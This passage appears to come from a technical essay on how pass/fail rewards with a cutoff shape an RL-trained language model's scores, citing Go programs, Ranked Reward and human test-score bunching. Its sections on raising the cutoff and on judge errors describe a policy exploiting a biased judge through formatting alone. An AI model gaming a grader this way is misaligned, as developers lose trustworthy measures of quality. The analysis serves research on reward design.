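### Filtering keeps the tail of the starting distribution

With a weak KL penalty, the best policy approaches the filtered model, which keeps the relative probabilities of all passing responses. Its scores therefore follow the part of the starting distribution that lies above the cutoff. If the starting scores are normally distributed with mean m and spread s, and the cutoff c is z = (c − m)/s spreads above the mean, the passing scores exceed the cutoff on average by

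$$s\left(\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)} - z\right)$$

The table applies this to the vaccine explanations, with a spread of 1 and a cutoff of 7.

| Starting mean | Passes that score between 7 and 7.5 | Average score of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 7.28 |
| 5 | 73% | 7.37 |
| 6 | 58% | 7.53 |
| 7 | 38% | 7.80 |
| 8 | 18% | 8.29 |

If the starting model is weak, most of the filtered model's scores are close to the cutoff. Most of the starting model's few passes were already there, because a bell curve falls steeply in its tail. Filtering removed the failures but did not move the passes closer to the cutoff.

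Passes near the cutoff also depend most on judge bias. Suppose the judge adds half a point for full formatting, and every explanation has it. Explanations that score between 7 and 7.5 would then fail without the bonus. They make up 73% of the filtered model's output if the starting mean (including the bonus) is 5, and 38% if it is 7.

With a continuous reward and the same KL penalty, the best policy instead multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the scores start as a bell curve, this moves the whole curve up by s²/β, the variance divided by the strength of the penalty, without changing its shape. The next table compares the two rewards for a starting mean of 5, ignoring the scale's upper limit.

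| Strength of penalty β | Pass rate, pass/fail reward | Average score of passes, pass/fail reward | Average score of all responses, raw-score reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7.37 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 7.37 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 7.37 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 7.37 | 15 |

As the penalty weakens, the raw-score reward raises the average score without limit, or in practice towards the top of the scale. The pass/fail reward changes how often the policy passes but not how well its passing responses score.

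Some developers replace the reference model with the latest policy during training, as Guo and colleagues did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This doesn't change the limit for a pass/fail reward, because filtering twice at the same cutoff has the same result as filtering once. With a raw-score reward, each replacement allows a further rise of s²/β.

A real policy can only approximate the filtered model. To match it, the policy would have to avoid explanations that score 6.9 while still writing those that score 7.1, but it may be unable to tell them apart, which would blur the edge at the cutoff. The policy may also collapse onto a few passing responses, as one did in Dymetman's experiment with three-digit sequences, and their scores could lie anywhere above the cutoff.

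### Without a penalty, the mean keeps rising

Now suppose there is no KL penalty and training can only move the whole bell curve, with its spread fixed at 1. Raising the mean from the cutoff of 7 to 9 then cuts the failure rate from 50% to 2.3%. A margin above the cutoff therefore raises the expected reward by making failures rarer, even though a passing response earns nothing extra for a higher score.

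The benefit of extra margin shrinks quickly. If each update moves the mean in proportion to the slope of the pass rate, the mean rises at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m-c}{s}\right)$$

If the mean takes 100 steps to rise from 7 to 8, it takes about 300 to rise from 8 to 9 and about 2,600 from 9 to 10. On a scale that continued past 10, the next point would take about 64,000. GRPO with groups of eight gives slightly more weight to prompts the policy nearly always passes, but this shortens the later stages by less than a third relative to the first. The mean keeps rising, but a training run of ordinary length would end with it two or three spreads above the cutoff.

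The slowdown also occurs without the bell-curve assumption. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a policy that can succeed, make an error or choose a fallback that earns partial credit. The paper proves that the gradient of the expected reward vanishes as the policy approaches saturation, where one outcome has nearly all the probability. The proof assumes only that a small change in the parameters has a bounded effect on the model's logits.

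Training can also change the spread, and this brings the mean to a stop. The pass rate depends only on the ratio (m − c)/s, so a policy above the cutoff can raise it either by moving further up or by becoming more consistent. If plain gradient steps adjust m and s together, they satisfy

$$(m-c)^2 + s^2 = \text{constant}$$

The policy therefore moves along a circle. If it starts with its mean score at the cutoff and a spread of 1, the mean can rise by at most one point, to 8, as the spread shrinks towards zero. If it starts with a mean of 5 and a spread of 1, the spread first grows to about 2.2 as the mean reaches the cutoff, then shrinks as the mean approaches 9.2. The scores then end up tightly clustered more than two points above the cutoff. The path is a circle only if the mean and the spread are equally easy to change, which may not be true of a language model.

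Noise in the judge also makes a margin useful, because an explanation that averages only slightly above the cutoff will sometimes fail.

### A price on each point of score

A higher score can have a cost. More thorough explanations may be longer, and the developer may penalise length. A second reward, such as one for plain language, may also fall as the first rises. Suppose that each point of raw score costs k in reward, so that training maximises

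$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-c}{s}\right) - k\,m$$

The mean now has a definite place to stop, where another point of score raises the pass rate by exactly as much as it costs. Setting the slope equal to k gives the margin

$$m - c = s\,\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{k\,s\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

The table shows this margin for a penalty of 0.05 per point of score, equivalent to losing five percentage points of pass rate.

| Spread of scores | Margin of the mean above the cutoff | Pass rate | Passes within half a point of the cutoff |
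|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 97.9% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 99.1% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 99.6% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 99.8% | 98% |

Scores pile up just above the cutoff only when raising them has a drawback and the policy is very consistent. A consistent policy needs a smaller margin to avoid failing by chance, so it settles closer to the cutoff. If the policy's responses vary widely, its scores stay well above the cutoff even though every extra point has a drawback.

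The penalty for each extra point can also keep a policy from reaching the cutoff. With a spread of 1, the slope of the pass rate equals the penalty of 0.05 both 2.0 points above the cutoff and 2.0 points below it. If a policy starts with a mean below about 4.96, the slope is smaller than the penalty, so training lowers its scores. With a spread of 0.25, this happens to any policy that starts below about 6.3.

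If training can move the bell curve but cannot filter it, the KL penalty increases with the distance moved. The divergence is (m − m₀)²/(2s²), where m₀ is the starting mean and s is the spread, so each further point adds more to the penalty than the last. With a starting mean of 5, a spread of 1 and β at 0.001, the best mean is about 9.96, compared with 7.37 for the filtered model. The shift has a divergence of about 12.3 nats and the filtered model only 3.8. The penalty therefore favours filtering, but a policy that cannot filter ends up with much higher scores. Real language models probably lie between these extremes, since they can learn to favour some kinds of explanation but cannot predict each score exactly.

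*LACONIC* (2026) provides some evidence that a policy settles near a limit when two goals compete. The method rewards correct answers to maths problems and adjusts the weight on response length during training to keep the average length within a budget. With budgets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's average response length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed close to it. The budget applies to the average, so the result does not show whether individual responses bunched at the limit.

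### How much Go programs win by

The best measurements of winning margins under a pass/fail reward come from the board game Go. The player with more points at the end wins, and programs such as AlphaGo learn only from wins and losses. The raw score is the difference in points, and the cutoff is zero. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that these programs choose weaker moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin.

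*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) measured the margins on a small, 9×9 board. Three strong networks played against themselves and against three weaker ones, with 400 games per setting. When the strong networks chose moves only to maximise their chance of winning, their average margin in the games they won ranged from about 7.5 to 20 points, depending on the opponent and on who moved first. These averages are far above the smallest possible win.

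These margins are also far below what the networks could have achieved. When Morandin and colleagues changed how the networks valued positions to favor larger wins, the average margin against the weakest opponent rose from 7.5 to about 31 points when the strong network moved second, and its chance of winning hardly fell. Against equal opponents the gains were smaller, and the networks won much less often when the change strongly favored extra points.

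This fits the idea of a safety margin. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning builds a lead while the lead makes winning more likely. After that, extra points don't affect its choice of moves. But an average doesn't show whether the margins bunch near zero. A Go program also differs from a language model because it searches ahead and estimates its chance of winning before each move.

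Training on the margin avoids indifference to the size of a win but can lead to fewer wins. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a program to predict and maximise the difference in points over 1.4 million games against itself. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, although it was clearly ahead in several. In balanced positions it often played for a bigger lead instead of a narrow win, and lost as a result. It was also weaker than comparable programs trained on wins and losses. A reward equal to the average score doesn't favour consistency, so a gamble that sometimes wins by a lot can score as well as a safe win by one point.

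### Raising the cutoff

If the policy nearly always passes, a developer can make it improve again by raising the cutoff. A policy with a mean of 9 and a spread of 1 passes a cutoff of 7 in 97.7% of cases, and the slope of its pass rate is 0.054. With the cutoff at 9, it passes half the time and the slope is 0.40. The advantages in GRPO also grow. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that their average size, ignoring the sign, is

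$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of the group that passes. This is 0.30 at a pass rate of 97.7% and 1 at a pass rate of 50%.

The training program can also move the cutoff automatically. In *SIBRE* (2020), the learner gets a positive final reward if its total score at least matches a threshold and a negative one otherwise. The threshold starts low and follows the average of past scores, so it rises as the learner improves. In *Ranked Reward* (2018), Laterre, Cohen and colleagues set the cutoff at a percentile of the learner's last 250 scores. They decided ties at random, because a learner that could pass by matching the threshold would get no extra reward for beating it.

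The trained networks had to pack boxes into the smallest possible container, with a raw score of 1 for a perfect fit. The table gives their average scores on three-dimensional problems.

| Reward | 10 boxes | 50 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| Pass above the 50th percentile | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| Pass above the 75th percentile | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| Pass above the 90th percentile | 0.871 | 0.817 |

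All the moving cutoffs beat the raw score here. Laterre and colleagues suggest that the raw score was hard to learn from because a perfect solution scored 1 and the next best 0.96. In two dimensions the differences were much smaller, and the 75th-percentile cutoff did slightly worse than the raw score on new problems.

One reason not to set the cutoff too high is that, on the bell curve, the slope of the pass rate falls from 0.40 with the cutoff at the median to 0.32 at the 75th percentile and 0.18 at the 90th. These slopes stay the same as the policy's mean score rises, so the mean rises at a steady rate. Laterre and colleagues point out that a cutoff set at a percentile of recent scores can also be unfair across prompts, because a good solution to a hard problem may score below an average solution to an easy one.

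Viswanathan and colleagues used reward clustering, which also avoids a fixed plateau, but they still list slower learning, and possibly a lower peak ability, as risks of coarse rewards.

KataGo, a Go program, uses a softer version of a moving cutoff. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), it maximises the reward for winning plus a smaller bonus that rises with the margin x:

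$$c_{\text{score}} \times \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here b is the width of the board, and c_score was first 0.5 and later 0.4. The curve is steepest at x₀, which KataGo resets to its predicted margin before each search, so a likely gain of a few points is always worth something, and an unlikely gain of fifty points is not worth much more.

Raising the cutoff can lead the policy to exploit a biased judge further. In the model where a unit of formatting counts b times as much as a point of quality, the pass/fail reward pushes the policy towards formatting and quality in a ratio that doesn't depend on the cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, both pushes weaken once the policy passes comfortably, which limits how far it exploits the judge. Raising the cutoff restores both pushes, and a policy that can no longer improve its explanations will meet the higher standard through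 formatting alone.

### Looking for a pile-up in the scores

No experiment on language models seems to have measured how densely raw scores cluster around a fixed cutoff before and after training. The closest studies measured other things. Laterre and colleagues tracked the share of solutions at each score throughout training, and almost all solutions were perfect near the end when the cutoff was the 75th percentile. But their cutoff moved with the scores, and the learner was not a language model. Viswanathan and colleagues tracked correct answers and hedging words, and Cole recorded only three grades per criterion, too few to show how scores are distributed near a cutoff.

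Mahmoud and colleagues offer indirect evidence. In their runs, exploitation was concentrated in a few recurring mistakes by the judge, such as passing a response that met only part of a compound criterion or treating something implied as stated. These sound like near misses that the judge let through, but a near miss in quality need not have a raw score near the cutoff, since a biased judge might give it a 9.

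Economists have a standard method for this kind of question. McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a density test that fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores on each side of a cutoff and compares their heights where they meet. The test statistic is

$$\theta = \ln f_{+} - \ln f_{-}$$

where f₊ is the estimated density just above the cutoff and f₋ is the density just below it. If nobody can control their score precisely, the distribution should be continuous and θ should be close to zero.

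A trained policy can have a large θ without a pile-up. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β), so its density jumps by that factor at the cutoff, and θ is 1/β. If β is 0.2, scores just above the cutoff would be about 148 times as common as scores just below it, even though the policy had only filtered out failures. If training instead shifted a smooth bell curve, θ would be zero even if most scores were close to the cutoff.

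A better check would compare the trained policy with the starting model by dividing the density of each passing score after training by its density before. If training had only filtered out failing outputs, this ratio would be the same at every passing score. A ratio that rose with the score would show that training had moved the policy towards higher scores, while a falling ratio would show crowding at the cutoff. With a starting mean of 5, about 228 of 10,000 samples from the starting model would pass, which is enough for a rough comparison. The judge would also need a fine scale, because with whole-number scores, every score just above a cutoff of 7 would be an 8.

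Studies of people have found clear bunching just above cutoffs. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied New York's high school exit exams, which local teachers graded. Unusually few students scored just below the pass mark and unusually many just reached it, and the pattern disappeared after the state reformed the grading. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found that carmakers adjusted vehicles so their fuel-economy ratings just qualified for better tax treatment.

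In both cases, people could see the score and the cutoff, and they could change a particular exam or car. A teacher could find another point for a student who had narrowly failed. A carmaker could measure a prototype, make it slightly more efficient, and stop when it qualified, because further improvements would cost money. A policy in ordinary training receives neither its raw score nor the cutoff. It cannot revise a response after the verdict, and a higher score brings no penalty unless the developer adds one. A coding model that can run the tests before it submits a program is more like the teacher and the carmaker, because it can stop as soon as the tests pass, especially if its reward falls with every extra step.
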